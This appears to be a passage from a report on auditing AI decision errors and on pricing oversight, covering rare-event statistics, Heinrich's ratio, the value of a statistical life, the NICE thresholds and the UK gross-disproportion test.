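The log leaves out every error that the reviewers missed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives some idea of how common undetected failures may be. In 19 of the 36 public AI incidents it could verify (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This percentage is not a good estimate for AI failures in general. Failures that an alert stops early are less likely to become public, which raises the figure, but the dataset also excludes failures that nobody discovers, which lowers it.

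The log also records reviewers' mistakes as corrections. At the benefits office under design B, reviewers rightly restore 160 disability payments and wrongly stop 10. All 170 changes look the same in the log because each is a reviewer disagreeing with the AI system. A manager who counts changes will report 170 severe errors prevented, when the net number is 150.

Someone has to re-examine a sample of cases, with more time and better information, to separate good changes from bad ones and find the errors reviewers missed. The sample has to be large because severe errors are rare.

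### Sampling error for rare events

Suppose the office audits n decisions and finds no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The approximation is a little high for small samples. After 20 trials without a failure, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots. After 50 trials the figures are 6% and 5.8%.

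*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI system. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviewed, the limit is 0.14%, or one in 701. For an office that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, one in 701 would mean about 1,400 severe errors. The office actually makes 500 a year, and at that rate a sample of 2,100 decisions would contain no severe errors about 35% of the time. The office would need about 6,000 decisions without a severe error to claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below one in 2,000.

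An audit that finds only a few severe errors still leaves the yearly total uncertain. Suppose the office audits 10,000 of the AI system's decisions and finds 5 severe errors. The best estimate is 500 a year, but the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 160 to 1,170. If every count in the chain scales with the error rate, the incremental cost of B over A per prevented severe error runs from about $10,300 at the low end of that interval to $1,400 at the high end. The number of errors the reviewers introduce probably depends instead on how many decisions they read, which stays at 50,000. Holding those errors at 10 widens the cost range slightly, to $11,900 at the low end and $1,380 at the high end.

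If the office's spending threshold falls inside that range, the sample is too small to show whether B is worth buying. An audit four times as large that found 20 errors in 40,000 decisions would narrow the range to about $2,100 to $5,700. But if auditing a decision costs as much as reviewing one, the larger audit would cost $400,000, not much less than the $500,000 spent on the reviews it was meant to assess. If the threshold were $15,000, the larger audit would be unnecessary, because B would be worth buying anywhere in the original range.

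These intervals assume that each decision is an independent draw from an unchanging AI system. If all 5 errors came from one faulty rule that affects a single group of claimants, the error rate is less certain than the interval suggests. A January audit also can't measure the error rate after a March update.

### Seeded errors and random audits

One cheap way to get more data is to plant known errors among the cases that reviewers read and see how many they correct. Because the office knows where the seeded errors are, it can also count the ones that reviewers miss. (It has to remove any that get through before they reach a claimant.)

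Suppose the office seeds 200 wrongly stopped payments and reviewers correct 160 of them. The correction rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. Across that interval, the counting chain puts B's incremental cost between about $3,600 at the low end and $3,100 at the high end, a small range. The extra reviews would cost $2,000. But seeding doesn't measure how often the AI system makes severe errors, and most of the uncertainty is about that rate.

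Seeding can also make a checker look better than it is. Kim and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble real ones, and that adding many of them makes false alarms look less important. In their example, a highly sensitive detector correctly passes 90% of sound reports. When 1% of reports contain an error, it raises about 10 false alarms for every true one. If a researcher planted errors in half the reports, the same detector would raise about 10 true alarms for every false one. The benefits office would face a smaller version of this problem, because 200 seeded errors would double the number in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers who see errors more often may also look harder for them.

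Random audits avoid these problems because they measure real errors at the rate they occur, including errors that no software flagged. They are expensive, but the office can lower the cost by auditing more heavily where errors are likely. After the checker has run, 10,000 audits of randomly chosen decisions would find about 3 severe errors, while 10,000 audits within the riskiest 5% would find about 40. The office still needs to audit some of the other 95% to learn whether the software that ranks decisions by risk has missed a whole class of severe errors.

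A benefits office could estimate how often a new version of its AI system will make errors by rerunning last year's claims through it, rather than waiting for a year of live decisions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar procedure that samples real conversations with the current model, has the new model write the next reply, and measures how often those replies go wrong. After release, the developers check the prediction by repeating the measurement on the new model's own conversations. The method works less well when people respond differently to the new system, because it replays only one step of each conversation.

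Both replays and audits can miss a type of error that hasn't happened yet, and nobody can seed an error they haven't thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method, gives a rough idea of how likely a new type is. For example, a naturalist can estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species as the share of sightings so far that were of species seen exactly once. Suppose 3 of the office's 5 severe errors came from the same faulty rule and the other 2 were each the only one of their type. The chance that the next decision contains a severe error of a new type is then about 2 in 10,000, which would mean about 200 such errors a year. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a figure like that would be a reason not to spend everything on fixing the faulty rule.

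An ordinary 95% bound holds if the office fixes its sample size in advance. If staff instead check the results every week and stop as soon as the numbers look good, they will too often stop when the results are good only by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound on the chance of a new type of failure that stays valid however often the tester checks it. On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

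### Whether minor errors predict severe ones

Minor errors are much easier to count than severe ones. If the two always occurred in the same proportion, the office could count its small underpayments for a month and multiply by a fixed ratio to get the number of wrongly stopped disability payments. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that hospitals would want such a ratio because serious harm is so rare that detecting whether a safety measure has reduced it can take a great deal of time and money.

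The ratio is named after Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and studied industrial accident reports. In the 1930s he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have also taken it to mean that reducing the accidents at the bottom will reduce those at the top in proportion.

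Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are lost. Later data are evidence against a fixed ratio. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) found that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied widely across studies of medication errors and emergency department visits. In British road accidents, the proportions changed systematically, which a fixed ratio can't explain. An effective safety measure can also change the ratio. Seat belts, for example, turn some severe injuries into minor ones without preventing crashes.

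A weaker claim is that places with more minor accidents tend to have more fatal ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested this on 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. They estimated how each additional incident of a given type changed a mine's odds of a fatal accident the following year. They then repeated the analysis with all the types together and adjusted for hours worked at the mine.

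| One more incident of this type | Odds of a fatal accident next year, taken alone | With hours worked and the other types included |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with days lost or restricted work | × 1.10 | × 1.01 |
| Injury needing medical treatment only | × 1.19 | × 1.01 |
| Reportable incident with no injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Taken alone, every type of incident predicts a later death. Most of the effect disappears in the last column, largely because big mines have more accidents of every kind. The remaining effect for the two middle types is too small to distinguish from zero. Disabling injuries still predict deaths, and incidents without injury do so very slightly. Yorio and Moore interpret their results as support for some kind of triangle, whose shape depends on how the analyst divides up severity. But the incidents that are frequent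 enough to count easily add very little information about deaths, so they are of limited help in setting a budget.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), the most direct test on AI systems, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available language models and scored each answer for severity from 0 to 4. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models only roughly, with a correlation of 0.44 against a target of 0.75 set in advance. The predicted counts were much worse, with only 4 of the 21 within a factor of 1.5 of the true number and the other 17 too low.

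This test moved from minor errors to severe ones and from easy questions to hard ones at the same time, and the change in difficulty seems to have caused most of the damage. On average, severe errors made up a similar share of all errors on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Minor errors were mostly facts the model recalled wrongly, while the most common severe errors were fabrications, so a fix for minor errors might not reduce severe ones. The results come from a single-author preprint on small and medium-sized models, and the AI judges that scored most of the answers agreed with each other only moderately.

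Near misses are a better guide than minor errors when they share a cause with the harm. A small underpayment may come from a rounding rule that has nothing to do with stopping payments. But a wrongly stopped disability payment that a clerk happens to restore before it is due starts the same way as one that leaves a claimant without money. The office can count all wrongful stops together to get a larger sample, and separately estimate the share that cause harm. It has to estimate that share again whenever it changes the AI system or the oversight.

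*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety reviews should ask whether an organisation learns from its near misses. If an office relies on staff to report near misses, the number may rise because staff have become better at reporting, or fall because they are too busy to fill in the form. Counting near misses in the random audits avoids both problems.

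## Setting the most to pay for one prevented severe error

At the benefits office, human review of the riskiest 5% of decisions costs about $3,300 for each extra severe error it prevents. That is worth paying if it is below the office's spending threshold. An organisation can base its threshold on what people would pay to avoid the harm, on what the same money would achieve elsewhere, or on what it expects to pay in compensation. For the same error, these methods can give thresholds that differ by a factor of ten or more, so the choice of method often matters more than how precisely it is applied.

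### What people will pay to avoid the harm

If an error can kill, economists usually price that risk with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on how much money people will give up to slightly reduce their own risk of death. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, analysts in the 1960s and 1970s used the victim's expected earnings instead. That method would have assigned almost no value to preventing the death of someone too disabled to work.

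Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need the same skills, and Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe this premium as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. Researchers take data on many workers and fit an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

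annual pay = base pay + (VSL × annual risk of death at work) + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million, a job that kills 4 more workers in every 100,000 each year pays $568 a year more than an otherwise identical job. Together, 100,000 workers receive $56.8 million a year for accepting 4 additional expected deaths, or $14.2 million per death.

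The method fails if the equation can't separate the wage premium for danger from the premium for other unpleasant features of the job. Roofers, for example, may earn more both because they can fall and because they work in the cold. The method also fails if workers don't have a fairly accurate idea of the risk.

Surveys avoid both problems by telling people the risk and asking what they would pay to reduce it. But respondents don't have to pay, and their answers often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone might offer $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and only $120 to remove a risk twice as large. Those answers imply VSLs of $10 million and $6 million.

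In 2013 the US Department of Transportation followed the unanimous advice of five economists and relied only on recent wage studies that used the US census of fatal injuries at work. It found 15 studies, discarded 6 and averaged the other 9 to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department considered two of the discarded estimates, about $22 million and $36 million, implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million.

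The US Department of Transportation has since raised its value of a statistical life every year to keep up with prices and real incomes, without changing the underlying method. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

That figure is less precise than it looks. Researchers may report only the estimates that seem most plausible, which biases any average of published results. *Best estimate selection bias in the value of a statistical life* corrects for this bias in several ways. The corrected value of a statistical life is $11.4 million using every reported estimate based on the census of fatal injuries, but $3.5 million using only the best estimate from each study, whatever its data source.

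The wage studies also cover small risks that workers have at least some chance to understand. The US Department of Transportation assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as large. It accepts that this assumption breaks down once the payment takes up a large part of a person's income. For a 1-in-1,000 risk the payment would be $14,200, which may be most of what a disability claimant has to live on for a year. (Using the VSL to price human extinction stretches the assumption much further.)

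The benefits office can reduce this problem by pricing the risk before anyone knows whose payment will stop. One decision in 2,000 is a severe error. If one severe error in 1,000 leads to a death, the average decision carries a 1-in-2-million risk of death, and removing that risk is worth about $7. Disability claimants bear all of this risk, but if they account for a tenth of decisions, removing it is still worth only $71 for each of their decisions.

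Even when the risk is priced in advance, it is still unfamiliar and involuntary for claimants. Unlike a roofer, who chose the job, they chose neither the AI system nor the office that uses it. People valued safety on the London Underground more highly than safety on the roads partly because passengers lacked control, so claimants might want the office to spend more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) suggests.

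Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, so the department uses one VSL for everyone in the United States, whatever their income. An organisation that works in several countries still faces the problem, because *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* proposes that each country adjust a US figure to its own income. The adjustment depends on the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. For a country with a tenth of US income, an elasticity of 1 reduces $14.2 million to $1.4 million, while the elasticity of 0.55 that the department used in 2008 reduces it to $4 million.

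A company that followed this advice would buy less oversight for its poorer users. That can be defensible if the users pay for the oversight, since they may have more urgent uses for the money, but it is much harder to defend if the company's shareholders pay.

Some officials would rather not use a figure. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of air-pollution rules. The agency said the dollar values had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Critics quoted in Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* replied that the EPA now valued a life at zero.

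The EPA denied that it had priced the benefit at zero, and leaving a benefit unpriced is not the same thing. But any decision the agency makes about a rule still implies a price. If the value of a statistical life is uncertain, it is better to repeat the calculation with a high and a low value, as the US Department of Transportation requires, than to leave the benefit unpriced.

### What the same money would achieve elsewhere

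An organisation with a fixed budget can buy more oversight only by cutting something else. Suppose the benefits office would pay for reviews by cutting the caseworkers who help people apply. Suppose also that those caseworkers prevent one equally serious loss for every $2,000 spent on them. Spending $3,300 to prevent a loss through review would then do more harm than good, however much claimants would pay to avoid that loss. The office should therefore spend at most $2,000 on reviews for each loss they prevent.

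Health economists have tried to measure this kind of displacement in the NHS. NICE compares the cost of most new medicines with a threshold range per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which rose from £20,000 to £30,000 to a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. Under NICE's guidance, the new range applies to medicines and other technologies in its technology appraisals. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases keep a range of £100,000 to £300,000, and the severity multipliers are a separate adjustment.

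The government agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal that exempts British medicines from US tariffs for at least three years. When ministers announced the increase, NICE (2025) said it was meant to improve the operating environment for drug companies in the UK.

Ministers also took the power to set the threshold. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), they can direct NICE on the threshold but not on its other methods, and NICE no longer has to consult on changes that follow from a direction. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the government's consultation, 76% opposed dropping the duty to consult, and many respondents feared political interference. The department answered that elected politicians should decide what share of the health budget to spend on new treatments.

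That answer has some merit. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, argues that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, which can include economic growth as well as health. But it also asks whether the new range was based on any evidence.

The old range had little evidence behind it either. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) traces it to judgments that NICE made in its early years, when nobody had measured what extra NHS spending achieved. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York published an influential estimate of about £13,000 per QALY. They compared local parts of the NHS that spent different amounts on the same diseases, allowed for differences in need, and estimated how many deaths the extra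 spending prevented. They then converted the effects on death and illness into QALYs.

If that is right, £1 million spent on a medicine at £35,000 per QALY gains about 29 QALYs, while the services it displaces would have produced about 77. Some people defend the higher threshold as a correction for inflation, since the old range hadn't changed in two decades. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that a threshold based on displaced spending should depend on what the NHS can achieve with its money, which needn't move with prices.

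Later York estimates go as low as £6,000 per QALY, and the health department uses £15,000 in its own assessments, according to *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a critical appraisal of the group's recent work. All these figures are well below £25,000, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one research group produced the estimates and the department's figure draws on the same evidence.

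The 229,000 deaths in that title are an estimate for the whole trade deal. Besides raising the threshold, the deal commits the UK to doubling the share of national income it spends on new medicines by 2036. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, calculate that this will divert £44.7 billion from other NHS care in England. They also estimate that the NHS can avert a death for £153,000. At that rate, the diverted money would avert about 292,000 deaths, so their total of 229,000 implies a higher cost of about £195,000 per death.

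The critical appraisal objects that nobody will ever observe these deaths. They are projected from the average effect of past spending, and there would be fewer if managers cut the least useful services first. The appraisal also applies the £153,000 figure to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which is meant to show that the method leads to implausible conclusions. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because pay rises do displace other care if the total budget is fixed, and it is useful to know how much care they displace.

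The appraisal's stronger criticism is that Cross and colleagues count no health gains from the new medicines. But those gains may be small. NICE expects the higher threshold to add 3 to 5 medicines or new uses a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends, so much of the extra money may go on higher prices for medicines the NHS would have bought anyway. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports a more favourable estimate from the drug companies' trade body. The 15,000 figure counts patients who might gain, but a fair comparison would also count those who lose other care.

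Much of this argument depends on where the money comes from. A government spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services. If ministers pay for it with new money, the NHS loses nothing and the cost falls on taxpayers. Cross and colleagues point out that the NHS has to fund the deal from budgets set six months before the government agreed to it. BMJ Group (2026), which published their analysis, says the estimate applies if the NHS gets no extra funding.

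The evidence on health grounds is against the rise, and the better case for it is economic. In April 2026 the drug company AstraZeneca announced £300 million of investment in England, which its chief executive and the prime minister both attributed to the new pricing arrangement. A government may decide to pay for investment and tariff-free exports through the price of medicines, but it should then show how much it is paying and what it expects in return. Cross and colleagues want ministers to publish the official assessment of the deal, and so do their critics.

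An organisation that borrows this method for AI oversight has to ask what it would cut to pay for it. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, cites York research suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing illness could produce 618,000 QALYs, or one for about £4,900. That supports spending more on prevention, but £4,900 is the right threshold for medicines only if the NHS would cut prevention to pay for them.

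The method can also give a far lower price for a death than willingness to pay does. The US VSL is $14.2 million, while the York figures suggest that the NHS can avert a death for £153,000. The countries differ, and NHS patients are often older than the workers in wage studies, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. If the public would pay much more to prevent a death than the NHS currently needs to spend, that is a reason to give the NHS more money. Until it gets more, its managers still have to compare each purchase with what they would cut. (A fixed oversight budget implies a price in the same way.)

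Displaced spending is a less useful guide for a private company. If a bank pays for more checks by cutting advertising, nobody can express the lost advertising as a number of severe errors. Displaced spending works best as a guide where one budget pays for several ways of preventing similar harm.

### What the organisation expects to pay for its errors

A company can instead ask what an error will cost the company itself. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call this the "price of error" and define it as the amount the organisation deploying an AI system would pay to avoid one mistake. They show how to estimate it, using a wrong medical diagnosis as an example.

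Their estimate is the average cost of a malpractice suit multiplied by the chance that an error leads to one. They had no direct figure for that chance, so they used Bayes' theorem, which gets it from the share of suits that involve an error:

P(suit, given an error) = P(error, given a suit) × P(suit) ÷ P(error)

They took their inputs from published research and rounded them heavily:

- The average payout is $485,348, which they round to $500,000.
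- Two-thirds of suits follow a genuine medical error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim each year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, they put this at one suit per 100,000 diagnoses.
- One adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. Since a person may receive several diagnoses in that time, they assume that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore 2/3 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1/100, which is 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by $500,000 gives a price of error of $333.

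Zellinger and Thomson also give the price as about $1,000, which doesn't follow from these inputs. It would follow if 1 diagnosis in 300 were wrong instead of 1 in 100. This threefold discrepancy is worth resolving because it could change a decision. They tested arrangements in which a cheaper AI model answers first and passes doubtful questions to a larger one. With waiting time priced at $10 a minute, using the larger model alone generally became the better choice only once an error cost about $1,000. Those tests used mathematics questions, so they are a poor guide to medicine.

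The $333 is uncertain for other reasons too. The calculation makes the price too high by treating all the errors in the two-thirds figure as wrong diagnoses, when that figure covers medical errors of every kind. It also omits legal fees and damage to the hospital's reputation, which makes the price too low.

Even with better inputs, the calculation would count only the hospital's loss. By these figures, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no suit, so the calculation ignores them. Many wrong diagnoses do no harm, but patients can be badly hurt and still not sue because they never learn of the error or can't afford a lawyer. Suppose 1 error in 100 does $500,000 worth of harm and the rest do none. The average harm is then $5,000 per error, 15 times the $333 price. A hospital with a $333 threshold would turn down a check that costs $1,000 per prevented error, even though the check would spare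 patients five times that much harm on average.

Expected liability is a poor measure of what a firm should spend, but it is still worth calculating because it predicts what the firm will spend if nobody makes it spend more.

### The benefits office's threshold

The benefits office counts claimants' losses as well as its own, so it bases its threshold on the harm caused by wrongly stopping a disability payment. All the inputs except the VSL are invented. The office assumes that 1 severe error in 1,000 leads to a death, for example when someone can no longer afford medicine or heating. At a VSL of $14.2 million, it values that risk at $14,200 per error. It adds $15,800 for other losses.

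| Loss from one severe error | Value |
|---|---:|
| Risk of death (1/1,000 × $14.2 million) | $14,200 |
| Illness and missed treatment | $6,000 |
| Eviction and debt | $5,000 |
| Distress and time spent appealing | $4,800 |
| Spending threshold | $30,000 |

The office will therefore pay up to $30,000 to prevent one severe error. The table leaves out the missing payment because the office holds that money and pays it back to the claimant after a successful appeal. It also leaves out the office's cost of hearing appeals, because the office subtracts any saving on appeals from the cost of oversight.

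The risk of death is the hardest input to check. With 500 severe errors a year and no oversight, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means one death every two years. The office could watch its own cases for a decade and still not know whether the true risk was half or double that. It would need evidence from larger groups of people who lost a similar income.

The threshold would fall to $17,220 if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and rise to $157,800 if it were 1 in 100. Cutting the VSL to a third would lower the threshold only to about $20,500. The office would therefore learn more by studying what happens to people whose payments stop than by refining the VSL.

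None of these changes affects the choice to review the riskiest 5% of decisions, which costs about $3,300 per extra severe error prevented. They could matter for a more expensive design.

The $30,000 maximum depends on the office being able to get more money when the benefits justify it. If its budget were fixed, the office would also have to check what the money could achieve elsewhere, as in the caseworker example. However, the British legal test of gross disproportion can require an organisation to pay more for safety than this kind of calculation would justify.

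If the office counted only its own liability, it would set a much lower limit. Suppose 1 in 50 claimants whose payments are wrongly stopped wins compensation, and the average award is $20,000. The office would then expect to pay $400 per severe error, so even the automated checker, at $1,000 per prevented severe error, would look too expensive.

Larger awards could close the gap, but with only 1 claimant in 50 winning, each winner would need to receive $1.5 million for the office to expect to pay $30,000 per severe error. Fines don't depend on claimants going to court. If auditors found half of all severe errors, a $60,000 fine for each one found would have the same effect. The auditors would need to be independent of the office, which would otherwise save $60,000 every time it failed to find an error.

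## Limits on risk and the test of gross disproportion

The benefits office will pay up to $30,000 to prevent a severe error, whoever would have suffered it. A risk limit, by contrast, is a level of risk that an organisation may not exceed, whatever the cost. The organisation weighs costs against benefits only once the risk is under the limit. British safety law favours spending on safety even when the risk is below the limit. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also say they will keep risk to an acceptable level, but they rarely say what that level is in numbers.

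### The average claimant and the most exposed one

Suppose 100,000 of the office's 1,000,000 decisions a year concern disability payments, one for each claimant. If 500 of those 100,000 decisions contain severe errors, and one severe error in 1,000 leads to a death, the average disability claimant has a 1-in-200,000 chance each year of dying because of an error.

Now suppose all 500 errors fall on 1,000 claimants whose medical records are in a format that the AI system misreads. Each of them has a 50% chance of losing the payment and a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying. The office would still expect one death every two years, and at $30,000 per error it would pay no more than before to prevent them. But if it also had a limit of 1 in 10,000 on any claimant's yearly risk of death, it would have to fix the fault, have people handle those claims, or stop using the system for them.

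The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects companies to assess the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard. An office that did this would look for the 1,000 claimants instead of relying on the average.

A strict limit can also misdirect money. If 10 people face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 9,000 and 100,000 others face a risk of 1 in 11,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires the organisation to help the 10 first. Yet it can expect one death every 900 years among the 10 and about nine deaths a year among the others. The organisation therefore also needs a rule for risks below the limit.

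### Three regions of risk

HSE set out such a scheme in 1992 for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other risks. As HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its guidance on major accident hazards, explains, the scheme has three regions:

- Unacceptable risk lies above the limit.
- Tolerable risk lies below the limit, but is tolerable only if the organisation has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
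- Broadly acceptable risk is low enough for the organisation to accept without further measures.

In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

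If the nuclear figures applied to each claimant at the benefits office, the average disability claimant's risk of 1 in 200,000 would be in the tolerable region, but the risk to the 1,000 claimants with misread records would be well inside the unacceptable region. Regulators chose those figures for nuclear plants, though, and people may reasonably want a different limit for a risk from a government office.

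HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* bars a company from using a favourable cost-benefit analysis to keep running an unacceptable risk or to argue against a legal duty. The company also can't use one to avoid recognised good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* states that the regions are also meant to cover risks that nobody can quantify. The regulator has to judge which region such a risk belongs to, and careful people may disagree. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on reasonable practicability but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

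### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, but its accepted meaning comes from an older case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and walls of an underground mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may refuse the measure only if he shows "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

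In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the Edwards test, it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay more than the benefits are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to keep five employees from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

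Inspectors settle most cases without arithmetic, by comparing what a company does with recognised good practice. They use the Edwards comparison when a case is complex or a technology is too new to have an established practice, which is probably true of much AI oversight.

A company cannot use a shortage of money as a reason to refuse a measure. HSE says it must treat large and small companies alike, so a company's finances are not considered in the test. Under the displaced-spending method, by contrast, a fixed budget can lower the threshold.

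HSE also counts costs more narrowly than the benefits office does. It includes only the company's own costs, minus any savings from the measure. A claimant's wait for a reviewer would therefore not count as a cost of oversight. But if a measure moves some of the same danger onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit, much as the office subtracts the severe errors its reviewers introduce.

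### The disproportion factor

HSE turns the test into a short calculation. A company may refuse a measure only if

C ÷ B > F

C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it prevents, and F is the disproportion factor. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, F is 1. For oversight, B is the number of severe errors prevented times the spending threshold λ, so the rule is to refuse a design only if its cost per prevented severe error exceeds F × λ. At the benefits office, a factor of 2 would raise the maximum from $30,000 to $60,000, and a factor of 10 would raise it to $300,000.

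HSE has published rules of thumb for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Its inspectors of other hazardous sites used similar figures. HSE says that it "has not formulated an algorithm" for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider, so inspectors have to judge each case.

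HSE's worked example is a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year. The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. The values are from 2003.

| Harm from an explosion | People | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
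| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Removing the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even for such a serious accident, so it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

The estimates behind such calculations can easily be wrong by a factor of 3, and HSE expects companies to allow for this before they refuse a measure. A £200,000 safety system for the plant would cost about 22 times the estimated benefit, which looks grossly disproportionate. But if the true chance of an explosion is three times the estimate, the benefit is about £28,000 and the ratio falls to 7. If the threshold for gross disproportion is a ratio of 10, the company would then have to buy the system.

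HSE also wants the judgment to reflect the number of people who could die at once, because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. Most of the research that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed contradicts that belief. A company can still have good reason to use a larger factor for a disaster, since nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare events well.

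### The case against paying more than the benefit

With a factor of 10, the chemical company could have to spend £13.4 million for each death it expects to prevent, although HSE values preventing a death at £1.3 million. If another measure could prevent a death for £1.3 million, the same money would prevent 10 deaths if spent there. This is the economists' main objection to the Edwards test.

The waste can be greater when a company chooses between several measures. HSE tells companies to compare each measure with the present situation, then adopt the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose one measure at the plant removes 90% of the risk for £10,000, and another removes all of it for £90,000. The second costs 9.7 times its benefit, so it passes if the factor is 10, and the company must choose it. But the extra £80,000 prevents only £928 more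 in harm, so the extra cost is 86 times the extra benefit. An inspector could avoid this result by applying the factor to the extra cost and the extra benefit.

The objection is strongest where one budget pays for several kinds of safety. A private company might otherwise have paid the £80,000 to its shareholders, in which case spending it on safety need not reduce anyone else's protection, though £80,000 is still a lot to spend on £928 of safety.

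Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the conflict between the gross-disproportion rule and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. One argument they give for the rule is that it makes those responsible less likely to try to avoid a safety improvement. A company usually estimates the cost of a measure itself and has a reason to exaggerate. If the chemical company claimed that an £8,000 measure would cost £16,000, it could refuse under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the benefit is £9,283. With a factor of 2 it would have to go ahead, as an honest cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

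This argument justifies a factor about as large as the likely exaggeration. That could easily be 2 or 3, but a factor of 10 would be justified only if companies distorted their figures very badly. HSE makes the related argument that giving more weight to the benefits as risk rises partly compensates for imprecise estimates. But if an analyst has already used cautious estimates, applying a large factor as well counts the same caution twice.

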